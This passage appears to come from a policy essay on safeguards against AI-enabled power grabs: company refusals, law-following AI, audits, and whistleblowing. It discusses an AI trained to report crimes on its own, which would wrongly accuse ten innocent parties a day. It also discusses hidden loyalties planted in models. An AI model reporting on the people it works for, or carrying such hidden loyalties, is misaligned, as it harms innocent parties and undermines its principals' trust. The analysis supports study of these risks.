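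Punishing a refusal weakens that check further. In the earlier example, five companies each had an 80% chance of refusing to help a head of state seize power, so all five would refuse 33% of the time. If seeing one company lose its government business lowered each company's chance of refusing to 50%, all five would refuse only 3% of the time. The courts' distinction between choosing another supplier and punishing the first one therefore matters a great deal to anyone who fears the government. Someone who fears companies can accept it too, because the department can still buy elsewhere.

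The dispute also shows a limit of law-following AI. Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" is close to what a law-following system would provide. Such a system would refuse illegal surveillance but help with any surveillance the law does not prohibit. Congress could settle the matter by enacting Anthropic's two restrictions, or different ones, for every supplier. Elected representatives would then have made the decision, and the president couldn't avoid the restrictions by changing contractors.

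### Measures that work against most actors

No safeguard in the table helps in all four columns. Audits for hidden loyalties come closest, because a foreign spy, a founder or a small group of officers could plant such a loyalty in a model. Forethought recommends working to prevent these loyalties and improving information security, whether a country has one AGI project or several. Both measures address tampering without giving anyone new authority to decide what the models are for.

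Audits create a security risk. The most reliable ones require access to the training data and the model's internal workings, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Every auditor with that access is another person whom China could recruit or a president could pressure. Using two auditors chosen by different bodies makes a cover-up harder, but it also makes theft easier because more people have access.

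Transparency and whistleblower protection also work against most domestic actors, but they depend on witnesses. A company that replaces 900 of its 1,000 researchers with AI has lost 90% of the people who might report a crime. Developers could train the AI to report crimes itself, but if it handled 10 million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in a million, it would accuse ten innocent people or organisations every day. Sending its reports to a human investigator first would protect them, provided the investigator didn't work for the person under suspicion.

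Combining safeguards can reduce how much risk one of them shifts to another actor. If law-following AI in government and industry cut the company risk by a tenth and the government risk by three-tenths, the total would fall from 23% to 17.7%. Adding the cruder oversight law would then bring it to 17.6%, assuming neither measure changed how well the other worked. On its own, that law raised the total by one point, but here it lowers it by 0.1 points because there is less government risk for it to increase. A legislature that wants to give officials more power over AI companies therefore has good reason to restrict the government's own AI first.
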